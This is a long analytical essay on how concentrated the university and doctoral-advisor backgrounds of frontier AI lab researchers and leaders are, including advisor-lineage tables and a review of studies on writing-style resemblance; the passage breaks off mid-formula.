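A few people make the decisions about safety, and a count of the whole workforce doesn't show how concentrated their training is. If three labs had OpenAI's mix of universities and each drew its head of safety at random, the chance that at least two of the three went to the same university would be about 14%, and the chance that all three did would be about 0.5%. Boards do not pick heads of safety at random, and the true figures could be much higher if the field is small and has a few well-known training grounds.

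### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek names its contributors on its papers, so outsiders can study it more easily than most labs. The Hoover Institution (2026), a policy institute at Stanford University, examined the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers in a study published in June. Of the 271 whose affiliations it had, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 (30%) had at least one American affiliation. The remaining 46 had evidently been abroad, but not in the United States.

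Because affiliations are unknown for 85 of the 356 authors, the share with purely Chinese careers could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. In the 31-person core team that appears on all seven papers, only ten people are recorded as having purely Chinese careers. The people most central to DeepSeek's work therefore seem to have more international careers than the rest, although the records for some of the other 21 may be incomplete.

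*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), the Hoover Institution's earlier study, took DeepSeek authors' affiliations from OpenAlex, so its records do not show where they earned their degrees. Of the 49 authors with American ties, 31 had spent just one year in the country, which is too short for a doctorate.

Some of the matches look wrong. Zegart and Johnston found DeepSeek authors with current posts at Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and Health First. The software probably confused people with the same name, although a language model company could conceivably have worked with a hospital. Merging two careers can add a foreign affiliation but cannot remove one, so such errors would make the 80 too high and the 145 too low. They would also make DeepSeek's staff look more experienced than they are, since the nine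 authors who supposedly spent five or more years in America averaged 4,541 citations.

Not all the authors are researchers either. DeepSeek's V3 paper, one of the seven, credits 197 people, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering. Another 30 worked in data annotation (labelling examples for the model to learn from) and 17 in business and compliance.

How concentrated DeepSeek looks depends on what counts as one institution. Zegart and Johnston linked 21 of the 211 authors they could study to Peking University, 16 to Tsinghua, and ten each to Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing. They linked 18 directly to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, and 53 when they included its network of 153 affiliated institutes. The share of author pairs with one of these five institutions in common is 2.6% if only the academy's direct affiliations count, and 8.1% if its whole network is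 treated as one institution. The narrower count is the more sensible measure of shared training, because students at two institutes in different cities may have had no teachers in common.

These counts also allow an estimate of cross-lab overlap. Tsinghua trained three of the 87 ChatGPT contributors and appears in the records of 16 of the 211 DeepSeek authors, which gives 0.034 × 0.076, or 0.26%. Peking University, with one ChatGPT contributor and 21 DeepSeek authors, adds 0.11%. No American institution appears in the records of more than three DeepSeek authors. Stanford appears in two or three, which adds at least 0.15%. The total is about 0.5%, or one pair in 190. Even if three DeepSeek authors had been at each American university in AMiner's top ten, which is certainly too generous, the overlap from these universities would be only about 1.1%.

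A ChatGPT contributor was at least four times as likely to share a university with a colleague as with a DeepSeek author. The comparison uses degrees for one group and affiliations for the other, and it compares a team from 2022 with authors from 2024 and 2025. Neither problem seems large enough to eliminate the gap. DeepSeek staff's American experience does little to connect the companies because the 49 people who have it were spread across 65 institutions in 26 states.

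### Chinese degrees at OpenAI

The Economist found that 15% of GPT-5 contributors, about 72 of 483, had a Chinese degree. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff as well as AI researchers. If a third of them did no technical work and none of that third had a Chinese degree, the share among technical staff would be 22%.

For ChatGPT, AMiner found that six of the 87 people credited (7%) had a degree from a Chinese-speaking university, including one with a master's from Taiwan. The share may have doubled in under three years, although OpenAI may not have credited people by the same rule both times.

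In the 2025 study, 98% of DeepSeek's authors had been at a Chinese institution. Applying the overlap formula to countries instead of universities gives about a 15% chance that a random GPT-5 contributor and a random DeepSeek author have both been at a Chinese institution. The estimate for universities was around 1% or less. The country figure makes the labs look more closely linked, but only the university figure comes close to measuring the kind of tie that could pass on a professor's judgement.

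The order of the degrees also matters. All five ChatGPT contributors who had studied in mainland China did so as undergraduates and then moved to the United States for graduate school. Three earned doctorates there, at Stanford, Maryland and Indiana.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Tsinghua labs

Public data on the other companies is much more limited. *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map*, a report by the recruitment firm discovr, used LinkedIn profiles from December 2025 to compare 61 of Anthropic's research engineers with 94 potential hires. It found that 46% of the 61 had doctorates and described the team as leaning towards Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, but gave no counts for those universities. The sample covers about 2% of the company, which had around 3,000 employees by May 2026, according to the organisation chart compiled in *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026).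 Anthropic had only about 300 employees at the end of 2023, so any count from then or earlier leaves out most of its current staff.

Cambridge accounts for 11 of the 94 candidates, followed by Oxford with six, EPFL with five, and University College London and the University of Amsterdam with four each. A third of the candidates worked at Google DeepMind, so these counts are one of the few indications of where that lab's European staff may have trained. However, the candidates are not a representative sample of DeepMind staff, because the recruiter chose people who suited particular vacancies at Anthropic.

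discovr also reports that 11 universities appear in both groups. A number like this is a poor substitute for cross-lab overlap. It grows as the groups get bigger, and a university with one person in each group adds as much to it as a university with 20.

Researchers from the same university may also have trained in different disciplines. When Anthropic had 24 technical staff, 12 had doctorates, nine of those in physics and none in machine learning. A Stanford-trained physicist at Anthropic and a Stanford-trained computer scientist at OpenAI would count as a match in every measure here, though they might never have taken a class together.

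The published details about Meta's researchers concern their origins. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the company named 11 researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China. Birthplace is weak evidence of where someone did a doctorate, and researchers educated abroad may also have earned a later degree in the United States. Eleven prominent recruits also cannot show where the thousands of other people at Meta trained.

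Tsinghua's role in Chinese labs is easier to illustrate than to measure. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) describes a lab at the university where Tang Jie taught several leaders of Chinese AI, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. This link between two important people doesn't show what share of Moonshot's researchers came from Tsinghua. At DeepSeek, the university accounts for only about 8% of authors.

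The groups with enough data compare as follows. "Matching pairs" is the chance that two different members have a university or institution in common.

| Group | People | Top three | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT contributors, any degree (AMiner) | 87 | 36% | up to 5.0% |
| OpenAI employees, any degree (Mortensen) | about 1,480 | 31% | about 5% |
| DeepSeek authors, Academy network as one institution (Zegart and Johnston) | 211 | 43% | about 8% |
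| DeepSeek authors, direct Academy affiliations only (Zegart and Johnston) | 211 | 26% | about 3% |
| Candidates for Anthropic's London office (discovr) | 94 | 23% | about 2–4% |

### Is this more concentrated than elsewhere?

One benchmark for the 5% figure comes from merger cases, where American competition authorities have since 2023 treated a market as highly concentrated when its index exceeds 0.18. All the groups in the table are well below that. But the threshold is meant for judging when companies can raise prices, and nobody knows how high the index must be before shared education starts to narrow the range of ideas.

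University hiring is a closer comparison, because professors also need years of research training. *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) found that a quarter of the institutions had trained between 71% and 86% of the professors in computer science, business and history in the United States, depending on the field. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman and colleagues, 2022) covered all fields. It found that 80% of professors with American doctorates had trained at about a fifth of the universities, and 13.8% had trained at five of them (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford).

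The top five universities account for about 42% of OpenAI's employees on Mortensen's base and 46% of the ChatGPT team, roughly three times the 13.8% that Wapman and colleagues found for professors. Some of that gap is an artefact. The professor figure covers every subject, and different universities lead in different subjects, so any single field would show a higher share. The OpenAI counts also include bachelor's and master's degrees and count some people twice. A fair test would compare computer science professors with lab researchers who have computer science doctorates, but no public data yet exist for the lab researchers.

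The "quarter of institutions" measure would instead understate concentration. The ChatGPT team came from about 43 universities, and the top quarter of them supplied 63% of the people, which makes the team look less concentrated than academia. But the 43 include only universities with someone on the team, whereas Clauset and colleagues' list also included departments that had placed hardly anyone. Adding the many universities with nobody at OpenAI would push the 63% up towards 100%.

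Another baseline is the supply of graduates. If Stanford awards 13% of all relevant degrees, random hiring would be expected to make 13% of OpenAI's staff Stanford graduates. The White House report counted 1,484 American doctorates in computer science in 2022 and another 205 in programmes named "artificial intelligence". These national totals do not show which universities award the most, but the report also gives the share of AI-relevant degrees awarded by public universities, which was 73% of bachelor's degrees, 58% of master's degrees and 71% of doctorates.

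Public universities are less prominent among OpenAI's leading sources than in AI-relevant degrees. Among the 14 American universities in Mortensen's table, the four public ones (Berkeley, UCLA, Washington and Illinois) have 31% of the alumni. In AMiner's top ten, Berkeley and Georgia Tech have 32% of the alumni of American universities. Large public universities probably make up much of the unlisted remainder. But unless many people appear in Mortensen's table more than once, the public share would reach only about 52% even if every remaining person in his base of 1,480 had gone to an American public university. That is still below the public share of AI-relevant degrees at any level.

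OpenAI therefore seems to recruit from a narrower set of universities than the supply of graduates would predict. Three universities account for about a third of the staff. This fits the claim that a few universities trained a large share of them, but not the claim that nearly everyone at a frontier lab went to the same few places.

None of these counts is broken down by doctoral group. The same formulas could be applied to advisors instead of universities. The resulting concentration would usually be far lower, and it could exceed the university figure only if an advisor had moved between universities. For example, the four people with Berkeley doctorates in AMiner's tables form six pairs. The number of those pairs that share an advisor could range from zero, if all four people had different advisors, to six, if they all had the same one.

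## Tracing advisors across rival labs

Counts by university don't show whether two Berkeley graduates at rival labs had the same advisor. Finding out requires looking up each person, which is feasible for founders and research heads because there are few of them and most have public biographies.

The analyst first sets a rule for whom to list, then records each person's doctoral advisor from a thesis, homepage or genealogy record, or enters "no doctorate". Two labs are linked directly if people at each had the same advisor. They can also be linked through a longer lineage, for example if a leader at one studied under a professor and a leader at the other studied under that professor's former student. The analyst then counts the lab pairs with at least one link, out of all possible pairs (28 for eight labs).

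Each person is counted only at their current lab. Ilya Sutskever, for example, co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence. If he were counted at both, his advisor, Geoffrey Hinton, would appear to link the two companies only because Sutskever changed jobs.

### The leaders of eight labs

These posts change quickly. In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu studied under Yann LeCun at New York University (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Jakub Pachocki was still OpenAI's chief scientist in September (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). At Meta, Dawn Song became vice president of AI research in June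 (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*), and Alexandr Wang was chief AI officer in October (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). For Anthropic's founders, the table uses the eight people who Fletcher and Khan say left OpenAI to start it.

The last column gives the basis for each entry about training. "Reported" marks a widely repeated account that an analyst should still check against the person's thesis or CV.

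| Lab | Person | Doctorate | Advisor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki | Carnegie Mellon, computer science | Gary Miller | Reported |
| OpenAI | Wojciech Zaremba | New York University, computer science | Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus | Biography |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | No doctorate | – | Reported |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Princeton, physics | Michael Berry and William Bialek | Reported |
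| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan | Harvard, physics | Nima Arkani-Hamed | Reported |
| Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | Stanford, physics | Unknown | Reported |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Ben Mann, Chris Olah | No doctorate | – | Reported |
| Anthropic | Jan Leike | Australian National University, computer science | Marcus Hutter | Thesis |
| Anthropic | Andrej Karpathy | Stanford, computer science | Fei-Fei Li | Biography |
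| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | New York University, computer science | Yann LeCun | Constantin |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | University College London, cognitive neuroscience | Eleanor Maguire | Reported |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Lugano, computer science | Marcus Hutter | Thesis |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang | No doctorate | – | Reported |
| Meta | Dawn Song | Berkeley, computer science | Doug Tygar | Reported |
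| Meta | Shengjia Zhao | Stanford, computer science | Stefano Ermon | Reported |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman | Berkeley, computer science | Pieter Abbeel | Reported |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | No doctorate | – | Reported |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Toronto, computer science | Geoffrey Hinton | Biography |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon, computer science | Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen | Reported |
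| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | No doctorate | – | Reported |

Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, appears under Anthropic because he joined it in 2026. The table covers 24 people and leaves out others who arguably belong in it, such as Yang's co-founders at Moonshot, so the number of links is a minimum.

Two of the 28 pairs of labs have leaders who shared an advisor. LeCun's former students connect OpenAI to Google DeepMind, and Hutter's connect Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Including advisors' advisors adds at least one pair, Safe Superintelligence and Moonshot, through Hinton. The overlap is smaller when counted by person. The 15 leaders with doctorates form 90 pairs across different labs, and two of those pairs (2%) had the same advisor.

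Matching the same leaders by doctoral university gives a different set of links: OpenAI and Google DeepMind (New York University), OpenAI and Moonshot (Carnegie Mellon), Anthropic and Meta (Stanford), and Meta and Thinking Machines (Berkeley). Only the New York University leaders also had the same advisor. At Carnegie Mellon, for instance, Pachocki studied graph algorithms and Yang studied language models, under different professors.

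Two of the three advisor links join labs that job moves also connect. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Among these leaders, only the advisor link between Safe Superintelligence and Moonshot joins labs that job moves do not.

### Toronto, and the link to Moonshot

That connection runs from Toronto through Pittsburgh to Beijing. Salakhutdinov took his doctorate under Hinton in 2009 and later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where he and Cohen supervised Yang. Sutskever, who also studied under Hinton, is therefore a kind of academic uncle to Yang.

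This tie is weak, though. Sutskever and Salakhutdinov were both in Hinton's group, but Sutskever did not teach Yang, and the two may never have met. As a student, Yang co-wrote *XLNet*, a 2019 paper on language models, with Salakhutdinov, Quoc Le of Google and others. Anything Moonshot has in common with an American lab could have come from that collaboration or from reading published papers.

Hinton's other students went to several companies. Volodymyr Mnih joined DeepMind and was lead author on its research into learning to play Atari games. Jimmy Ba became a professor in Toronto and then co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Alex Krizhevsky, who built a landmark image classifier with Sutskever and Hinton in 2012, went to Google. A broader list of labs or senior staff would therefore show more links through Toronto than the table does.

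### Mila, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and Tsinghua

None of the 24 leaders studied under Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. His former students are easier to find in research posts. Ian Goodfellow, who invented a way of generating images by having two networks compete, worked at both OpenAI and Google, and Razvan Pascanu went to DeepMind. Mila's widest influence probably came through a 2014 paper in which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced attention, a method that lets a network weigh different parts of its input. Every lab now builds on attention, whether or not it has hired anyone from Montreal.

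Berkeley shows why the university is too large a unit for tracing researchers' training. Schulman came from Abbeel's group, which worked on robots and reinforcement learning, while Song studied computer security under Tygar. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team until 2021, took his doctorate in theoretical computer science under Umesh Vazirani. According to *Decrypting Sora's 13-member team* (Yuan, 2024), Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's video generator Sora, both studied computer vision under Alexei Efros. Brooks's move to Google DeepMind later in 2024 put two of Efros's former students to work on video generation at competing labs.

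At Stanford, Karpathy worked with Li on connecting images to text, while Zhao worked with Ermon on generative models. Yang Song, another of Ermon's students, moved from OpenAI to Meta in 2025, as Zhao did, so their shared training does not connect rival labs today. Abbeel also trained at Stanford, under Andrew Ng, who supervised Quoc Le too. Through Abbeel, this gave Google DeepMind a lineage link to Schulman at Thinking Machines until August 2026, when Le left Google DeepMind to help found a company called Discovery Loop.

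Oxford's ties are mostly to DeepMind. In 2014 Google bought two small companies that Oxford researchers had started, and their staff joined DeepMind. The new staff included Andrew Zisserman, a computer vision professor, and his former doctoral students Karen Simonyan and Max Jaderberg. Simonyan later became chief scientist at Microsoft AI. Oxford is also linked to Toronto through Yee Whye Teh, an Oxford professor and DeepMind researcher who was Hinton's student.

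The best-known Tsinghua tie dates from Yang's undergraduate years, when Tang Jie taught him. Tang's lab gave rise to Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. If only doctorates count, Z.ai and Moonshot have no link through Tang, although he may have influenced Yang more than many advisors influence their doctoral students. The analyst could record such ties in a separate column. Adding them to the doctoral count for Tsinghua alone would make Chinese labs look more connected than American ones, because nobody had looked for undergraduate mentors at the American labs.

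### Leaders from other fields, and leaders without a doctorate

Nine of the 24 leaders have no doctorate, so a diagram of doctoral advisors cannot include them. Among them are Altman, Wang, Murati and Liang, who respectively lead OpenAI, Meta's AI work, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, half of the eight labs. Any outlook those four share did not come from a doctoral advisor.

Most of Anthropic's founders also fall outside the main lineages. Five of the eight have no doctorate, and the other three trained in physics. Dario Amodei's thesis was about how networks of nerve cells fire together. Kaplan worked in theoretical physics before AI, and Fletcher and Khan credit him with originating neural scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. At Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Jumper also came from other fields. Hassabis studied memory in London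 and found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new scenes. Jumper's doctorate was in theoretical chemistry.

The people closest to safety decisions also have varied academic backgrounds. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at Anthropic, has a bachelor's degree. Anca Dragan, who took charge of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, studied robotics at Carnegie Mellon under Siddhartha Srinivasa. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Apart from Legg and Leike, no two of these people had the same advisor. The 2017 paper that Legg, Leike and Amodei wrote on learning from human judgements also came from a mixed group, including Christiano, its first author, and Tom Brown, who had no doctorate.

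### Is the field as insular as Fletcher and Khan claim?

Fletcher and Khan describe frontier development as deeply insular. They say its technical lineages go back to a few institutions and a limited number of people, and its safety assumptions come from "a single culturally homogenous group". Their evidence is a network of about 60 named people and 40 organisations, linked by relationships such as jobs, research collaborations and investments. They do not include doctoral supervision in their examples of these relationships.

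Fletcher and Khan, then, mostly use "lineage" to mean a chain of employers. People moved from Google Brain, Google's former deep learning group, to OpenAI, and later from OpenAI to Anthropic and Thinking Machines. This is useful evidence about job moves but provides little information about doctoral groups, because the people who passed through Google Brain had trained in very different places. Fletcher and Khan's examples include Sutskever, a student of Hinton's; Amodei, a physicist; and Olah, who has no doctorate.

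The network is also not a systematic sample. Fletcher and Khan work backwards from products that succeeded, and they describe the 60 as people with key leadership roles. This approach tends to include people who moved between famous companies and miss those who stayed put or worked elsewhere. The company histories cover five American firms, and the discussion of personnel adds labs such as Mistral in France but has no section on a Chinese lab. Fletcher and Khan call the network small and dense, partly because of how the diagram looks. As with diagrams of alumni, showing that the density is unusual would require a comparison with another industry.

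Tracing advisors also contradicts some of Fletcher and Khan's details. They suggest that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, may be the most significant attempt yet to bring a different lineage to the frontier. LeCun's technical views differ from those of the big labs, but he and Hutter are the only advisors in the table with former students at two of those labs. Fletcher and Khan also list cognitive science among the disciplines missing from the field, yet a co-founder of DeepMind has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. They may be right that a small circle of people has founded and staffed most of the leading Western labs, but their evidence doesn't show that doctoral training is similarly concentrated.

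### How tracing goes wrong

An analyst who starts from a famous professor will nearly always find some connection. Two of the leaders of OpenAI's Sora team, Brooks and Peebles, had the same advisor, Efros. Yuan looked into all 13 members of the team. Aditya Ramesh, also a leader of the project, had only a bachelor's degree, another member had studied art, and Yuan could find almost nothing about several others. An article about Efros's influence on OpenAI could therefore be accurate about Brooks and Peebles but still mislead readers about the team.

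One safeguard is to follow all of a professor's students, including those who never joined a lab. Fan and Cheng (2023), in *Visualization Supporting Talent Portrait Generation*, mapped the careers of 17 people who earned doctorates under one statistician at the University of Toronto. Most took academic posts in the United States and Canada, and some went into industry. If two of the 17 had ended up at rival labs, a search that began at the labs would have found only those two.

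The links depend on which advisors are counted. Zaremba had two, and the connection between OpenAI and Google DeepMind requires counting LeCun as well as Fergus. Yang's connection to Toronto likewise requires counting Salakhutdinov as well as Cohen. If only Fergus and Cohen were counted, only Legg and Leike's link would remain. Counting master's supervisors would add links, such as one between Zaremba at OpenAI and Karpathy at Anthropic, because Fergus did a master's degree at the California Institute of Technology with Pietro Perona, who was also Fei-Fei Li's doctoral advisor. The simplest solution is to publish two counts, one with every formal doctoral advisor and one with only the main advisor.

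Postdoctoral posts, temporary research jobs taken after a doctorate, cause even more confusion. LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and then spent about a year in Hinton's group in Toronto, and informal family trees of the field often show him as Hinton's student. That mistake makes Zaremba and Kavukcuoglu Hinton's academic grandchildren, links OpenAI and Google DeepMind each to Safe Superintelligence and Moonshot, and raises the number of connected pairs from three to seven out of 28. Similar mistakes are possible with the Sora team. According to Yuan, Li Jing took a physics doctorate at MIT before doing postdoctoral research with LeCun at Meta, and Ramesh worked on projects in LeCun's lab as an undergraduate. Either experience may have mattered a great deal, but neither makes the person a doctoral sibling of Kavukcuoglu.

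Tracing advisors back too many generations connects everybody. Fan and Cheng traced the academic ancestors of a mathematician at Stony Brook University to Newton and Galileo, and they note that such searches commonly end at Leibniz or Newton. This is unsurprising, because if every professor trains five students who become professors, one person has 25 academic grandchildren, 625 descendants in the fourth generation and more than 15,000 in the sixth. A sensible limit is the advisor's advisor, with a separate count for each generation. Running the same search on a random group of computer scientists of similar age would show how many links turn up by chance.

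Missing records can distort the results too. Fan and Cheng advise against guessing unknown entries, and suggest analysing only the complete ones if no more than 5% are missing. McCandlish's advisor is the one unknown out of 15, or about 7%, which is above that limit. Fan and Cheng also warn that the genealogy databases cover only mathematics and computer science. An analyst who relied on them and dropped the blanks would lose physicists, chemists and neuroscientists first, and would then find that computer science lineages dominate the labs.

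### When the advisors join the labs

Many advisors also left universities in 2026, although all of this assumes that they stay while their students scatter. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, lists several. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic.

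Dawn Song, Li and Koyejo joined Meta within about two months of each other. Li had been a postdoctoral researcher with Song at Berkeley, and all three had founded a security company, Virtue AI, with Carlos Guestrin of Stanford. As with Legg and Leike, an outsider could not easily tell which of these ties explains any agreement among the three.

Companies have hired advisors and students together before. Google hired Hinton, Sutskever and Krizhevsky in 2013, the year before it bought the Oxford companies. AI professors have also been leaving universities for years. In a study cited in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year. Of those, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies.

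AI labs have recently hired well beyond computer science. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review, reports that the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI and that Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors between them. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic and then left the university permanently, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this academic year, and their dean told Business Insider that she worries about losing faculty to the labs, as The News International reports in *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). These hires make the labs' staff more varied, because few of them trained in the groups that produced the first generation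 of AI researchers.

A rough count by The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). If each of the 80 would otherwise have graduated one doctoral student a year, universities would lose about 80 doctorates a year, or roughly 5% of the 1,689 in computer science and artificial intelligence that the White House report counted for 2022. The real loss is probably smaller, since some of the 80 work in other subjects and some had already stopped supervising. But it would be uneven and could be severe in the few groups that have sent the most people to the labs.

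Past moves suggest that most professors who join AI companies will not return to universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. About 70% of those who moved to companies were still at a company five years later, and researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, according to 爱范儿's account of the study. A professor who leaves at 35 might otherwise have supervised students for another 30 years. Researchers who leave for good also publish 65% fewer papers a year, according to a summary of the research, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, so outsiders learn less from them. Before ChatGPT, several labs let academics keep part-time university posts and go on training students. Some professors believe this has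 become less common and others see no change, as Fortune reported in *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

Replacements are scarcer than they used to be. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by 爱范儿, 41.6% of new AI PhDs took academic jobs in 2011, but only 20% did in 2022. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

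Doctoral training could become more concentrated as a result if the remaining students crowd into fewer groups. It could also matter less if more people skip the doctorate and learn research inside a company. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says professors used to spend time in industry and bring what they learned back to their students. 张 reports that Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay, because it is hard to give up the labs' computing power and return to graduate students who have very little.

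## Testing whether doctoral training leaves a lasting mark

The fact that researchers at two rival labs shared an advisor matters only if the advisor changed them. Former students usually resemble their advisors, but some of the resemblance may predate the doctorate, as Leike's interest in Hutter's theory did. Students look for professors who share their interests, and professors pick applicants whose work they like. The resemblance that results from these choices is a selection effect, as opposed to a training effect, which the doctorate itself produces.

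Simple comparisons between students of different supervisors can be misleading. In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder found that economics students at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish if their supervisors had strong research records. This seems to be because these supervisors attracted and selected better students. There was no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor helped in itself.

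Assigning students to advisors at random would show whether doctoral training leaves a lasting mark, but universities do not do this, so researchers use other methods. One is to follow people over their careers. An effect of training should be absent before the doctorate and appear during it, and whatever remains decades later is the lasting part. Another is to compare students of the same advisor who never met, and so cannot have learned from each other. They may still be alike because they chose the advisor for the same reason. The most convincing evidence comes from events that removed advisors for reasons unrelated to their students, because the students did not choose the change.

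Studies using these methods measure how people work, how successful they become or what they believe. A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

### Writing style

The largest comparison of academic siblings is of their writing style. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (Manzo, 2026) covers 5,803 people from the Mathematics Genealogy Project who had each posted at least two papers as sole author. Manzo used only the abstracts of papers from before 2024, when chatbots had not yet changed academic prose much. A language model trained to recognise authors turned each person's abstracts into a list of 1,536 numbers. The distance between two people's lists (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) measures how differently they write.

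Manzo replaced one member of each pair with a random author from the same field and recalculated the average distance, repeating this 1,000 times for every kind of relationship. The table shows how much closer the real pairs were than the random ones. The last two columns give the results of the same test with two publicly available models, LUAR and StyleDistance.

| Relationship | Pairs | Main model | LUAR | StyleDistance |
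|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor and student | 2,501 | 39.9% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Siblings, same university | 6,038 | 34.2% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Siblings, different universities | 8,360 | 30.4% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Same university and field only | 57,250 | 3.2% | −1.0% | −0.6% |

In the main model, the average distance was about 0.083 for a random pair, 0.050 for an advisor and student, and 0.030 for two halves of one person's work. An advisor's writing is therefore about 62% of the way from a random person's to the student's own.

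The bottom row supports counting doctoral groups instead of universities. Two people who trained at the same university under different advisors write hardly more alike than strangers in the same field, and measurements with the two public models showed no resemblance. If the same is true of AI researchers, training at the same university, such as Berkeley or Stanford, has almost no bearing on how alike two people write unless they also shared an advisor.

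Some of the resemblance between siblings probably comes from their subject matter. Manzo's fields are broad (mathematics is one), so a number theorist's random partner may be a topologist. StyleDistance, which was trained to ignore content, puts siblings from different universities only 24% of the way from stranger to self, compared with 47% in the main model, although the two models give very similar results for advisors and students. Among the 473 advisors and students who write in different fields, the resemblance in the main model was 26.7%, compared with 43.2% for those in the same field.

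Native language also contributes to similarity in writing. Manzo compared 2,712 pairs of unrelated authors who shared a surname and a field, and found that they wrote 18.1% more alike than random pairs. Students who choose an advisor from their own country would therefore resemble that advisor in their writing before doctoral training began.

### Does fading resemblance rule out selection?

Manzo argues that the main result cannot be explained by selection, in which students choose advisors who already write as they do, because students grow less like their advisors over time. For 1,286 students with at least four dated papers, the average distance from the advisor rose about 7%, from 0.0526 in the earlier half of their papers to 0.0563 in the later half, with little statistical uncertainty. Manzo concludes that advisors impose their style early and students later find their own, which "refutes"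 the selection explanation.

Resemblance due to selection would also fade, so the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a student picks an advisor at 23 because their tastes are similar. The student's tastes will change over the next 20 years whether or not the advisor had any influence, and most changes will be away from the advisor's. Fashions in mathematical writing also change, and a student's early papers are usually closer in date to the advisor's than later ones are.

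The comparison also starts too late, because the students' first papers generally date from the doctorate or after it, when selection and training could both have affected them. Separating the two would require writing from before the student met the advisor, such as a bachelor's or master's thesis. If that early work were no closer to the future advisor's style than to that of other professors in the same specialty, but the doctoral thesis were much closer to the advisor's, this would be good evidence of training.

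Manzo's figures are more informative about how long the resemblance lasts. In their earlier papers, students were about 0.031 closer to their advisors than random pairs were to each other. In their later papers they were 0.027 closer, so nearly nine-tenths of the resemblance remained. The remaining resemblance could come from lasting habits formed during the doctorate, or from things that seldom change in adult life, such as a first language. Lazebnik and Rosenfeld, whom Manzo cites, studied 13.7 million publications and found that a scholar's style settles at around the thirteenth paper. This suggests that most people's writing habits are still forming when they graduate.

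Mathematicians make up 71% of the sample and computer scientists only 8%, but the resemblance seems to extend to computer science. When Manzo's software misidentified a paper's author, it picked the true author's advisor, student, academic sibling or someone from the same university 11 times as often as expected by chance, and nearly 17 times as often among computer scientists. Even so, only 8% of all the wrong guesses were of this kind.

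Sharing an advisor's writing style also doesn't mean sharing the advisor's beliefs. A student may learn to put the main theorem in an abstract's first sentence and still disagree with the advisor about which theorems matter. Leike could have written exactly like Hutter while proving results that undermined Hutter's theory.

### How widely researchers range

A scientist's willingness to enter new fields is closer to the kind of judgement at issue here. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, described each career with a simple formula:

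F ∝ N^β

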